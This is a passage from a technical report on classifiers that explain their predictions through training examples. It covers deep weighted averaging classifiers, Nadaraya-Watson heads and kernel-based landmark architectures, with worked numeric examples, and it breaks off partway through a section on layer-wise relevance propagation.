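# Classifiers that explain their predictions by pointing to training examples

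## How a classifier can use training examples as its explanation

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers learn from training examples, which are items that people have already labelled with the right class. One family of classifiers computes each prediction from stored training examples, or from reference points tied to them, and uses the same examples as the explanation. These designs suit work where someone has to check individual decisions and may look at the training data to do so, such as medical image analysis or social science research.

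### A prediction and the pictures behind it

Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. In *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) trained a network on it and printed a test picture beside the four training pictures that carried the most weight in classifying it. All four had the same label and contributed about equally. Anyone who doubts the prediction can judge whether the four pictures resemble the test picture in a way that matters.

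Their second, more instructive case is a pair of wide-legged trousers, which the network labelled correctly. The nearest training pictures also looked similar to the human eye, but their weights were low. Most trousers in the collection have narrow legs, so the network had few wide-legged examples to learn from. Card and colleagues read the low weights as a reason to be sceptical of this prediction, even though it was right.

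### From input to prediction

A neural network classifier has two parts. The first, the encoder, turns an input into a list of numbers called the embedding. A Fashion-MNIST picture starts as 784 numbers, one per pixel, and the encoder might reduce them to ten. If we treat each embedding as the coordinates of a point, the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the inputs are. Card and colleagues trained a version with only two coordinates so that they could plot it. The footwear classes ended up close together, and shirts were in the middle of related garments such as T-shirts and pullovers.

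The second part, the classification head, turns the embedding into class probabilities. The usual head is a linear layer followed by a softmax. The linear layer multiplies the embedding by learned numbers to get one score $s_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

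No training example appears in that formula. During training, each example shifts the network's numbers slightly, and the network keeps only the accumulated result of thousands of these shifts. A developer could therefore delete the training set afterwards and the network would return exactly the same predictions, but nobody can tell from the network which examples a given prediction depends on. Developers often look up an input's nearest neighbours in embedding space to get some idea. For an ordinary network, as Card and colleagues point out, this is only an approximation, because the head computes the probabilities directly from the embedding, without using the neighbours.

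A head that does use them needs a kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number saying how similar they are. A simple one is $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two embeddings. It equals 1 when the embeddings coincide, about 0.37 at a distance of 1, and about 0.02 at a distance of 2. Suppose three stored examples have kernel values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 with a new picture, and the first two are shirts and the third is a coat. The head adds up the values for the shirts and divides by the total, 1.5 / 2.0, to get a probability of 0.75 for "shirt". If all three values were a tenth as large, the probability would still be 0.75, although nothing in the training set would be very close to the picture. This is the trousers case, and it is why it helps to show the individual kernel values alongside the probability.

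### Built-in explanations, and what faithfulness leaves out

A person can read a built-in explanation from the computation that produced the prediction, as in the example of the shirts and the coat. Training data attribution instead estimates how much each training example affected the prediction of an already trained model, usually an ordinary one. Influence functions are one way to do this.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as other names for self-interpretable models, which have explanations built in. They write that "post-hoc" methods, the usual term for those that explain a model after the fact, often need a lot of computation and struggle to capture how the model really processes its inputs. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning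 through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, add that post-hoc explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation, but consider them particularly important where a transparent model is infeasible.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what the model actually computed. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) measures this by counting training examples. If the model uses *n* examples and the user sees *m* of them, the explanation is fully faithful when *m* equals *n*. The four clothing pictures are therefore only a partial explanation, since the network averaged over tens of thousands. The complete explanation is the list of weights in that average, which nobody would read.

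Even the complete list shows only which examples were close to the input and how close they were, not why the encoder put them there. The encoder determines which examples count as similar, and it is a neural network like any other. Card and colleagues concede that it remains difficult to explain why their model weights the training examples as it does.

In one of their own examples, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The input describes a 30-year-old in manual work with capital gains of 99,999, and the model predicts the higher bracket. The five nearest training examples, with weights from 0.883 down to 0.460, are people aged 22 to 56, employed and self-employed, in sales, clerical and repair jobs. All five also have capital gains of 99,999. Readers will conclude that the capital gains brought these people together, and they are probably right, but the explanation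 doesn't show which features made the examples similar. The five also share the 30-year-old's country and zero capital losses, and nothing in the explanation rules those out. The guess is harder to make and easier to get wrong with photographs, because two pictures can agree in outline, texture, lighting or background.

### Where the idea comes from

Predicting from stored examples is much older than deep learning. Wilson (1972) credits Fix and Hodges with the first nearest-neighbour rules, in 1952. The simplest version finds the closest stored example and copies its label, so that single example explains the prediction. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a bound on this rule's error rate. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve on a two-class problem. As the number of examples grows without limit, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule is at most $2R^*(1-R^*)$,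 provided the class probabilities vary continuously with the input. So if the best possible rule errs on 10% of inputs, the nearest-neighbour rule errs on at most 18% in this limit.

Kernel regression replaces the single neighbour with an average over all of them. Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, studied an estimate of this kind in a note of three pages, and Geoffrey Watson published on it in the same year. To predict a number $y$ for an input $x$, it weights the known value $y_i$ of each training example by the example's similarity to $x$:

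$$\hat{m}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

To get a classifier, replace $y_i$ with 1 if example $i$ belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. This gives the calculation with the shirts and the coat. The formula is still used in nearly its original form. For example, *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) turns it into a classifier and derives bounds on the probabilities it returns.

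Its main weakness is handling inputs made of many numbers. With 784 pixel values, even a large training set is sparse, so a picture being "near" is not very informative. The encoder removes this obstacle because the kernel can compare short embeddings instead of raw pixels. It also brings back the opacity described above, so the old method gains accuracy on images and text but loses some transparency. *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (2022) puts the same average on top of a neural network and uses the term "support set" for the labelled examples in the average, which may be all or part of the training data.

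A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. Cortes and Vapnik noted in their 1995 paper on the method that only a small part of the training data, the support vectors, determines that margin. They also showed that if the boundary separates the training data without errors, the expected error rate on new data is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. An average of 30 support vectors in 1,000 examples would mean an expected error rate of at most 3%. Support vectors have a drawback as explanations, though, because they are the members of each class closest to the other class and so tend to be poor illustrations of what the class normally looks like.

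Case-based reasoning, a separate tradition in AI, solves problems by adapting the solutions to earlier ones. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described it as a cycle of four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution if it fails, and retain the new case for later. Part of its appeal was that researchers had found physicians and car mechanics making diagnoses from remembered cases. The classifiers in this report generally perform only the first two steps.

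In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, which have explanations built in, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute. If an explanation matched the opaque model on every input, the model would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user can't know which.

Vidal and Ferry answer the objection that interpretable models are less accurate by citing what Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: on many real tasks, many different models reach nearly the same accuracy, so a builder can often pick a transparent one without sacrificing accuracy. This seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for any particular task, and Su and colleagues accept that inherently interpretable methods may perform worse.

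Classifiers with a neural encoder may meet Rudin's demand only in part. Vidal and Ferry quote Rudin and colleagues as saying that "understandable models have understandable flaws". This is true of the last step of these classifiers, where a user can spot a mislabelled neighbour, but a flaw in how the encoder arranges the examples is much harder to see. In 2022, Rudin and colleagues nevertheless named modern case-based methods as one of the grand challenges of interpretable machine learning.

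### Four designs

Anyone building such a classifier has to decide first what the prediction will draw on. There are four main options.

| What the prediction draws on | What the system stores | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| All training examples | The embedding and label of every training example, plus the originals for display | The most heavily weighted examples, with labels and weights |
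| Chosen landmarks | The landmarks, and a network that combines the input's similarity to each of them | The landmarks that counted most for the class, or against it |
| Learned prototypes | The prototypes, and the training examples closest to each | Training examples closest to the prototypes that decided the class |
| A transparent classifier on a trained encoder | The existing encoder, the new classifier and the training examples | The nearest neighbours, or the examples in the same tree leaf or cluster |

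The deep weighted averaging classifier of Card and colleagues belongs in the first row. It keeps every training example, so the storage it needs grows with the training set, but the embeddings are short and the builder can compute them once in advance.

Landmarks are real training examples that the builder picks as fixed reference points. *Explaining non-linear Classifier Decisions within Kernel-based Deep Architectures* (Croce, Rossini and Basili, 2018) gives the example of a system that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. The system should justify classing "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" as a question about a location by its similarity to "What is the capital of California?", a landmark with that label. The system's kernel compares the grammar and vocabulary of two sentences by a method fixed before the network is trained, so the similarity is easier to understand than it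 would be with a learned encoder. The layers that then combine the similarity scores are opaque.

The landmark design is a borderline case of built-in explanation because a separate procedure has to work backwards from the output to find the landmarks that mattered. The follow-up paper by Croce, Rossini and Basili, *Auditing Deep Learning processes through Kernel-based Explanatory Models* (2019), calls this a post-hoc mechanism, whereas the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) counts the kernel component as interpretation trained jointly with the model. Both descriptions are fair, since the comparison with landmarks is part of the prediction but the ranking of landmarks for display is not.

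A prototype is a reference point that the network learns during training. It represents a group of examples but may not match any of them exactly. Users can't interpret the prototype itself because it is a list of numbers, so the system has to show them real examples that lie near it. The faithfulness of the explanation then depends partly on how close those examples are to the prototype.

The fourth option does not require retraining the network. In 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed feeding the internal activations of a small neural network to a nearest-neighbour rule or a decision tree. Su and colleagues do this with modern language models. They caution that the new classifier can disagree with the original network on a given input, and that the examples explain only the new classifier's answer. Once built, a decision tree or a classifier that assigns inputs to the nearest cluster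 centre no longer needs the training examples to make predictions, so the system keeps them only to show as explanations.

All four designs work only if the user is allowed to see the training data, which rules out many uses involving medical or financial records. Su and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations are impossible when the data are private. Card and colleagues are slightly more hopeful, because a system can still disclose the labels and weights of the nearest examples while withholding the examples. The user then learns how unusual the input is, but can't check whether it sensibly resembles those examples.

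## Predicting with a weighted average of training labels

Card and colleagues build a deep weighted averaging classifier (DWAC) by changing only the last step of an ordinary neural network classifier. They keep the encoder, which can be any kind of network, and the linear layer after it, whose output now serves as the embedding. They then compute the class probabilities from the labels of the training examples instead of using a softmax.

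### The formula and a worked example

Let $h$ be the embedding of the new input, and let $h_i$ and $y_i$ be the embedding and label of training example $i$. As with the shirts and the coat, the new head divides the weight of class $k$ by the total weight:

$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} w(h, h_i)}{\sum_{i} w(h, h_i)}$$

The weight comes from a Gaussian kernel, which falls off smoothly with distance:

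$$w(h, h_i) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the two embeddings, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Card and colleagues fix $\sigma$ at 1/2, which makes the denominator 1 and gives the kernel $\exp(-d^2)$ from the previous section.

Take a training set of five examples, three of class A and two of class B, at the following distances from a new input.

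| Training example | Squared distance | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.25 | 0.779 | 41% |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 32% |
| B1 | 1 | 0.368 | 19% |
| B2 | 2 | 0.135 | 7% |
| A3 | 4 | 0.018 | 1% |

The weights for class A add up to 1.404 and all five weights add up to 1.907, so P(A) = 1.404 / 1.907 = 0.736. The last column and the labels completely explain this number. A3 hardly matters, since P(A) would be 0.734 without it.

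Distant examples can still decide a prediction if there are enough of them. Suppose the training set had 100 more examples of class B, each as far away as A3. Each would add only 0.018, but together they would add 1.83, and P(A) would fall to about 0.38. The classifier would predict B although the two nearest examples are both A, and a user who saw only those two would be misled. This seems to be uncommon in practice. On five of the nine datasets that Card and colleagues used, the ten nearest examples alone gave the same label as the full average at least 98% of the time.

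### Why one bandwidth is enough

In classical kernel regression, the user has to choose the bandwidth carefully. If it is too small, each prediction depends on only one or two neighbours, and if it is too large, the average blurs the differences between classes. Card and colleagues don't have to tune the bandwidth because their encoder is flexible enough to adapt to whatever value they fix.

If the linear layer multiplies every embedding by a number $s$, every squared distance is multiplied by $s^2$, which has the same effect on the weights as dividing $\sigma$ by $s^2$. In the five-example case, doubling the embeddings raises P(A) from 0.736 to 0.964, because A1 and A2 then have nearly all the weight. Halving them lowers it to 0.613. Training can therefore find a suitable bandwidth by adjusting the size of the embeddings. *Neighbourhood Components Analysis* (Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues,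 2004) made the same observation about an earlier method, in which learning the overall scale of the embeddings also meant learning how many neighbours to consult. A neural encoder can also stretch some regions of the space more than others, which no single value of $\sigma$ could do.

The drawback is that a distance of 1 may be small in one trained model and large in another, so users can't compare raw weights between models. Card and colleagues therefore compare the total weight behind a prediction with the totals for held-out examples, which gives the credibility score.

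### Training the encoder

The network learns by minimising the log loss, which is $-\log P$ for the correct class. In the worked example, the loss is 0.31 if the input belongs to class A and 1.33 if it belongs to class B.

Computing $P$ exactly would require the current embedding of every training example, and every training step changes all of these embeddings. Card and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They shuffle the training set, divide it into minibatches of $B$ examples, and predict each example from the other $B-1$ in its minibatch:

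$$\hat P(y_j=k \mid x_j) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B},\; i \neq j,\; y_i=k} w(h_j, h_i)}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B},\; i \neq j} w(h_j, h_i)}$$

The condition $i \neq j$ excludes an example's own label from the average when predicting that label, and training would fail without this condition. An example is at distance zero from itself, so its own label would get a weight of 1, the largest possible. If the encoder then moved all the embeddings very far apart, each example would be classified by its own label, and the loss would fall to zero without the encoder learning anything about similarity.

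Other researchers have long used the same shortcut for sums over a whole training set, and *Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization* (2022) describes it as widely used. It changes the goal slightly, because the log of a ratio computed on a small sample does not, on average, equal the log of the ratio for the full data. It also causes a practical problem when there are many classes. If an example's minibatch contains no other example of its class, the formula gives the correct label a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite. With equally common classes and minibatches of 32, this would happen to about 4% of examples if there were ten classes and about 86% if there were 200. With 200 classes, the builder would therefore need much larger minibatches or a sampling scheme that guarantees each example another from its class.

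The loss can be low when an input is close to only some examples of the right class. In the worked example, if A is the right answer, a small reduction in A1's squared distance lowers the loss more than 40 times as much as the same reduction in A3's. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, studied a loss of this form and found that a class can form several widely separated clusters and still have a low loss. This is useful for explanations because, given enough examples, wide-legged trousers could form their own cluster instead of being mixed with the narrow-legged ones.

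The new head takes more computation than a softmax. For a minibatch of $B$ examples with embeddings of length $h$, comparing all pairs takes on the order of $B^2h$ operations, while the usual head takes on the order of $Bhc$ for $c$ classes. With minibatches of 128 and ten classes, that is about 13 times as much, though both are usually small compared with the computation needed to run the encoder. Evaluation adds more computation than the head does, because the builder has to embed the whole training set again to measure accuracy on held-out data after each epoch (one pass through the training data). In Card and colleagues' experiments, an epoch took about 50% longer than for a softmax model of the same size, and the number of epochs was similar.

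A builder could save this effort by attaching the average to a network already trained with a softmax. Orhan (2018), in *A Simple Cache Model for Image Recognition*, tried this with several image classifiers, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) instead of distance. For one small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate rose from 7.7% to 11.1% when the average replaced the softmax. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it rose from 31.0% to 41.2%, although here Orhan could store only about 22% of the training examples. Mixing the two predictions worked slightly better than the softmax alone in every case. The average might have done somewhat better on its own with other network layers, because Orhan picked the layers that suited the mixture and did not search again for the average alone.

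Training with a softmax only requires examples of the same class to be on the right side of a boundary, not close together. In *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, Wang and Sabuncu found that an input's ten nearest training images shared its label more often when the encoder was trained through the weighted average than when it was trained with a softmax.

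### What the finished system stores

At prediction time, the average covers the stored embeddings of all training examples except any held out for validation. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, and Card and colleagues held out a tenth of them. The embeddings of the remaining 54,000 take up about 2 megabytes if each has ten numbers stored at four bytes per number.

The embedding can have any length, because distances can be computed in any number of dimensions, whereas a softmax needs one score per class. On Fashion-MNIST, a DWAC with ten-number embeddings matched the softmax model, and Card and colleagues could often shorten the embedding without losing accuracy. Accuracy dropped slightly with two numbers, as in their plot of the clothing. They also plotted Amazon product reviews. The formula treats the five star ratings as unrelated classes, yet the embeddings ran gradually from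 one star to five, presumably because reviews with neighbouring ratings share a lot of vocabulary.

The method also allows any encoder. For text, Card and colleagues used a network with attention, which gives each word a weight, so a user can also see which words got the most weight in the input and in each neighbour. They have released code that trains both the averaging and the softmax versions on images, tables and text.

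### The Nadaraya-Watson head

Wang and Sabuncu use the same average with a slightly different kernel. In their Nadaraya-Watson head, the share of support example $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h-h_i\rVert / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert h-h_j\rVert / \tau)}$$

and the probability of a class is the sum of the shares of its examples. The distance is not squared, so the weight falls more slowly at long range. In the five-example case, A3's share goes up from 1% to 7% and P(A) goes down from 0.736 to 0.669.

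The temperature $\tau$ has the same role as a bandwidth. Lowering it to 0.5 raises P(A) to 0.764, and raising it to 2 lowers P(A) to 0.627. Wang and Sabuncu leave it at 1 during training, which is harmless because the encoder can adjust the size of its embeddings instead. After training, when the encoder can no longer adjust, they tune $\tau$ on held-out data to improve calibration.

During training, each input's neighbours come from its own support set, drawn at random from the training data rather than from the minibatch. The only requirement is that the set include the input's class, which avoids the infinite loss. For most datasets, they used support sets of ten images. For the largest, with 10,000 species, they instead drew one set of 250 images and shared it among all 128 inputs in the minibatch to save computation.

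They also tested how to divide a fixed total of 40 input–support pairs per training step, using photographs of 200 bird species. Four inputs with ten support images each gave an error rate of 46.6%. One input with 40 support images gave 54.7%, and 20 inputs with two support images each gave 58.2%. They suggest that too few inputs make training unstable, while too few support images leave the network with hardly any wrong answers to compare against. The error rate varied little between four and eight inputs.

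Because the head has no learned parameters of its own, the builder can use a different support set for prediction than for training. Wang and Sabuncu compare four options for this set.

| Support set | What it contains | What a user can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Every training example | Any example in the average |
| Random | $k$ training examples from each class, drawn at random | The examples drawn, which may be untypical |
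| Cluster | $k$ cluster centres for each class | Nothing directly, because a centre is only a list of numbers |
| Closest cluster | The real training example nearest to each centre | A short list of fairly typical examples |

To find the centres, they apply k-means to the embeddings of each class. This standard algorithm divides points into $k$ groups and represents each group by its average. The average of a hundred bird embeddings is a point in the same space, but it doesn't correspond to any photograph. If a system reported that the input was close to centre 3 of the cardinals, the user would have no photograph to compare with the input.

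The closest-cluster option removes this problem with only a small increase in error. With one example per species and the smaller of the two networks, the error rate on the birds was 46.6% for cluster centres, 47.8% for the real images nearest to them, and 51.5% for random images. Using the full training set gave 47.0%. When one image was chosen per species, it was a typical specimen, and when nine were chosen, they showed a variety of poses and backgrounds. Using the full set nearly doubled the prediction time, from about 4.1 to 7.8 milliseconds, but this dataset had only 5,794 training images, and the time grows with the number of examples.

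Wang and Sabuncu suggest using cluster centres for routine predictions and the full set for the few that look problematic. This is sensible for debugging, but the two averages will sometimes disagree, and the examples then explain a label the system did not give. For decisions someone has to justify, it seems better to use real examples throughout. Judging by the figures for the birds, this lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

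Unlike the full set, the reduced sets give every class the same number of examples, so 100 distant examples of class B could not overturn the prediction as they did above. Whether this is an advantage depends on the task. If class B really is much more common, balancing the sets discards that information unless the builder adjusts $k$ for each class.

The support set also determines which labels are possible. Someone who knows that a bird must belong to one of 30 local species can remove examples of the other 170 from the support set without retraining, and the remaining probabilities will still add up to 1. A mislabelled example can be removed in the same way, but this only partly undoes its effect, because the encoder learned from it during training. *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head* (2023) describes two ways of choosing support sets during training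 that build in causal assumptions about the data, so that the encoder learns features that stay reliable when conditions change.

### Earlier methods with nearly the same formula

Neighbourhood components analysis trained an encoder through a weighted average of labels in 2004, before either of these designs. *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure* (Salakhutdinov and Hinton, 2007) replaced the method's linear map with a neural network, and the paper's training objective later became known as the soft nearest neighbour loss. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) used a similar average to recognise new classes from one or a few examples.

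| Method | Encoder | What each training example is compared with | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood components analysis | Linear map | All other training examples | Vote among the nearest neighbours |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss, as Frosst and colleagues use it | Neural network, at its hidden layers | The rest of the minibatch | Ordinary softmax |
| Matching networks | Neural network | A small support set from a few classes | Weighted average over a new support set |
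| DWAC | Neural network | The rest of the minibatch | Weighted average over the training set |
| Nadaraya-Watson head | Neural network | A random support set | Weighted average over a chosen support set |

Goldberger and colleagues wanted to find the distance measure that makes a nearest-neighbour vote most accurate. Gradient methods can't maximise this accuracy directly, because it jumps when a small change in the distance measure swaps one neighbour for another. So they imagined that each example picks a neighbour at random, with probabilities that fall with squared distance, and copies its label. The probability of copying the right label is the DWAC formula with the example itself left out. They maximised the sum of these probabilities. Maximising the sum of their logs, which is the DWAC objective without minibatches, gave very similar results. After training, they went back to an ordinary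 vote. A DWAC also predicts with the weighted average, so the user sees weights from the same calculation that trained the encoder.

Matching networks have the same form as the Nadaraya-Watson head, but they are meant to recognise new classes from a few examples. Vinyals and colleagues trained them in "episodes". For each episode they drew a few classes, typically five, took a handful of labelled examples of each as the support set, and had the network classify further examples of those classes. They then tested it on entirely new classes. Given one drawing of each of 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters, the network was right 93.8% of the time. Matching by similarity in an ordinary classifier's embeddings was right 69.5% of the time, which is more evidence that training the encoder for the comparison helps.

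Their guiding principle was that training and test conditions must match. The Nadaraya-Watson head doesn't follow this principle, since its encoder is trained with ten support images at a time but then predicts from thousands. The mismatch seems to do no great harm.

In their simplest version, the weights are the exponential of the cosine similarity, which would not work with a large training set. The cosine is between −1 and 1, so the heaviest example can have at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of the lightest. That is enough for a support set of 5 to 25 examples. But with a full training set in ten equal classes, the probability of the right class could never exceed about 0.45, even if all its examples pointed in the same direction as the input and all the others pointed the opposite way. Orhan avoids this by multiplying the cosine by a factor between 10 and 90 before taking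 the exponential.

Vinyals and colleagues also tried a version in which each example's embedding depends on the rest of the support set. This typically raised accuracy by about two percentage points on a harder set of photographs. But it would make predictions harder to explain, because the similarity of two pictures would depend on which other pictures were in the set.

Frosst and colleagues train a softmax classifier and use almost the same loss as a DWAC in the opposite direction, as a bonus for mixing the classes in the hidden layers. This raised average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 90.3% to 91.1%, possibly because it encouraged those layers to learn features that several classes share. In a network trained without the bonus, the classes also became more mixed in most of the later layers during training, and separated only in the last one. This doesn't conflict with the DWAC, which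 applies its loss only to the final embedding, but it suggests that neighbours in an earlier layer would make poor explanations of the predicted class.

### Variants from 2024 to 2026

The strongest results for this family are on tabular data, where deep networks have usually struggled against methods based on decision trees. *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2024) started from neighbourhood components analysis and added modern components one at a time. The resulting model, ModernNCA, is close to a DWAC but can predict numbers as well as classes. Across 300 datasets, it was significantly better than CatBoost, a leading tree-based method, on 114, tied on 81 and lost on 105.

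In their experiments on 27 classification datasets, replacing the nearest-neighbour vote with the weighted average improved the linear version's average rank from 3.19 to 2.96, where lower is better. A standard neural network ranked about the same, at 3.00. Plain distance worked better than squared distance, which favours the kernel of Wang and Sabuncu over that of Card and colleagues, at least for tabular data.

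ModernNCA also draws its neighbours differently, comparing each minibatch with a sample of the whole training set. Ye and colleagues found that sampling 30% to 50% gave better predictions than using everything. They think this is because the task becomes harder and more varied, which makes the encoder more robust to noisy neighbourhoods. Embedding a table row takes little computation, so a sample of this size is practical. With photographs, it would mean running a large network on thousands of extra images at every step. The exact sum over all examples takes even more computation, and *Improving Generalization via Scalable Neighborhood Component Analysis* (2018) concludes that it quickly becomes infeasible on large datasets.

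Some accurate models look up training examples to make a prediction but don't give a built-in explanation. TabR, a competitor that Ye and colleagues describe, also retrieves neighbours and weights them by distance. It then adds the result to the input's embedding and passes the sum through further layers. The neighbours influence the prediction, but their weights no longer determine it, so a list of them would be an incomplete explanation, and the user couldn't measure how much was missing.

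*GraphNNK* (2026) classifies graphs, meaning sets of points joined by links. It gives only some of the neighbours a weight above zero, so the complete explanation is a short list, whereas in a DWAC every training example has at least a tiny weight. However, it trains the encoder with an ordinary head and adds the new classifier only afterwards. With the encoder from the end of training, the new classifier was generally less accurate than the ordinary head, which the paper attributes to the new classifier's sensitivity to the quality and stability of the embeddings.

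Other recent work connects the average to attention, a mechanism used in large language models. *Survival Analysis as Imprecise Classification with Trainable Kernels* (2025) treats the weights as attention weights with learned parameters, so the kernel adapts to the data. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) states that a single unit of attention is algebraically identical to a Nadaraya-Watson average with an exponential kernel. Attention in a language model averages over pieces of the text the model is currently processing, not over labelled training examples, and many further layers then transform the result. The connection therefore does not mean that language models explain their predictions by training examples.

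## Predicting through a small set of landmark examples

A DWAC compares the input with every training example. A landmark model compares it with a few hundred of them and uses a trained network to turn the similarities into a prediction. The network doesn't use the landmarks' labels when it predicts, so similarity to a landmark, for example a question about a place, can count for or against any class. This makes the model more flexible than an average of labels, but makes it harder to tell what each landmark contributed.

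### The Kernel-based Deep Architecture

*Deep Learning in Semantic Kernel Spaces* (Croce, Filice and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Kernel-based Deep Architecture (KDA), the system used in the example about the capital of Zimbabwe. One of its tasks is sorting questions into six classes, such as location, number and human. It uses 500 landmarks drawn at random from 5,452 training questions. In their 2018 paper, Croce and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of choosing landmarks and found no significant difference.

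The system compares each new question with the landmarks using a tree kernel. A parser turns each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, and the kernel counts the fragments that two trees share. The tree kernels in the KDA also count different words with similar meanings, such as "football" and "soccer", as partial matches.

The result is a list of 500 similarities, $c$. A matrix multiplication turns $c$ into an embedding, and ordinary hidden layers and a softmax turn the embedding into class probabilities. The system computes only 500 kernel values per question, however large the training set is. Croce, Filice and Basili (2019), in *Making sense of kernel spaces in neural learning*, found that this takes much less computation than training and running a support vector machine with the same kind of kernel. In the 2019 study by Croce and colleagues, the KDA classified 93.6% of 500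 test questions correctly.

### From similarities to an embedding

Landmarks often resemble one another, so feeding $c$ directly to the network would give it redundant inputs. If 30 landmarks begin with "How many", a question with the same opening gets 30 high similarities that carry much the same information. The Nyström method, an established way to approximate a large kernel matrix from a sample of its columns, corrects for this overlap.

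Let $W$ be the table of similarities between the landmarks themselves. A standard decomposition writes it as $W = USU^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strength of each. The embedding is then

$$\tilde{x} = c\,U S^{-1/2}$$

Take two landmarks that have a similarity of 0.5 with each other and 1 with themselves. The decomposition gives strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, and the matrix that multiplies $c$ is

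$$U S^{-1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.577 & 1 \\ 0.577 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For an input with $c = (0.8, 0.4)$, the first coordinate is 0.577 × (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.693 and the second is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.400. The first measures how similar the input is to the two landmarks together, and the second shows which one it is closer to.

The dot product of two embeddings approximates the kernel value of the two inputs, even though the system never compares them directly. The approximation is exact if either input is a landmark. For example, landmark 1 has the embedding (0.866, 0.500), and its dot product with the input's embedding is 0.8, which equals their kernel value. The dot product of the input's embedding with itself is only 0.64, although the input's true self-similarity is 1. The missing 0.36 comes from the part of the input that neither landmark shares, which the network never receives. Two very different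 questions with the same similarities to the landmarks would therefore get the same prediction.

### Dividing the score among the landmarks

Suppose there are no hidden layers and one class has output weights of (1, 1). Its score is 0.693 + 0.400 = 1.093. To find each landmark's contribution, we multiply its similarity by the sum of its row in the matrix:

| Landmark | Similarity | Combined weight | Contribution |
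|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.577 + 1 = 1.577 | 1.262 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.577 − 1 = −0.423 | −0.169 |
| Total | | | 1.093 |

The contributions add up exactly because every step is linear. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* notes that each input to a linear model contributes its value times its weight, so the model's decisions are transparent. The split would remain exact if the builder also trained the projection matrix, an option that Rossini, Croce and Basili (2019) describe in *On the Readability of Kernel-based Deep Learning Models in Semantic Role Labeling*.

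The split is exact, but not unique. The input's embedding happens to be 0.8 times the embedding of landmark 1, so we could just as correctly credit landmark 1 with the whole 1.093 and landmark 2 with nothing. The two splits differ because the landmarks overlap. A contribution of −0.169 therefore means that more similarity to landmark 2 would lower the score if the other similarity stayed fixed, not that the input is unlike landmark 2.

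### Why hidden layers need relevance propagation

The hidden layers of a KDA use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive total and replace a negative one with zero. A landmark therefore has no single combined weight that applies to every input.

Suppose the network has two hidden units and its score is the sum of their outputs. Unit A adds the two coordinates of the embedding, and unit B subtracts twice the second coordinate from the first. For the input above, B's total is 0.693 − 0.800 = −0.107, so B outputs zero and the score is still 1.093. The table shows what happens if the similarity to landmark 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

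| | Similarity to landmark 2 is 0.4 | Similarity to landmark 2 is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of unit A | 1.093 | 1.051 |
| Output of unit B | 0 | 0.151 |
| Score | 1.093 | 1.201 |
| Credit to landmark 1 | 1.262 | 0.124 |
| Credit to landmark 2 | −0.169 | 1.077 |

The last two rows come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed to show which pixels of an image mattered to a classifier. The method starts from the score of a class and works backwards. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed into it. Croce and colleagues use the version known as the ε-rule:

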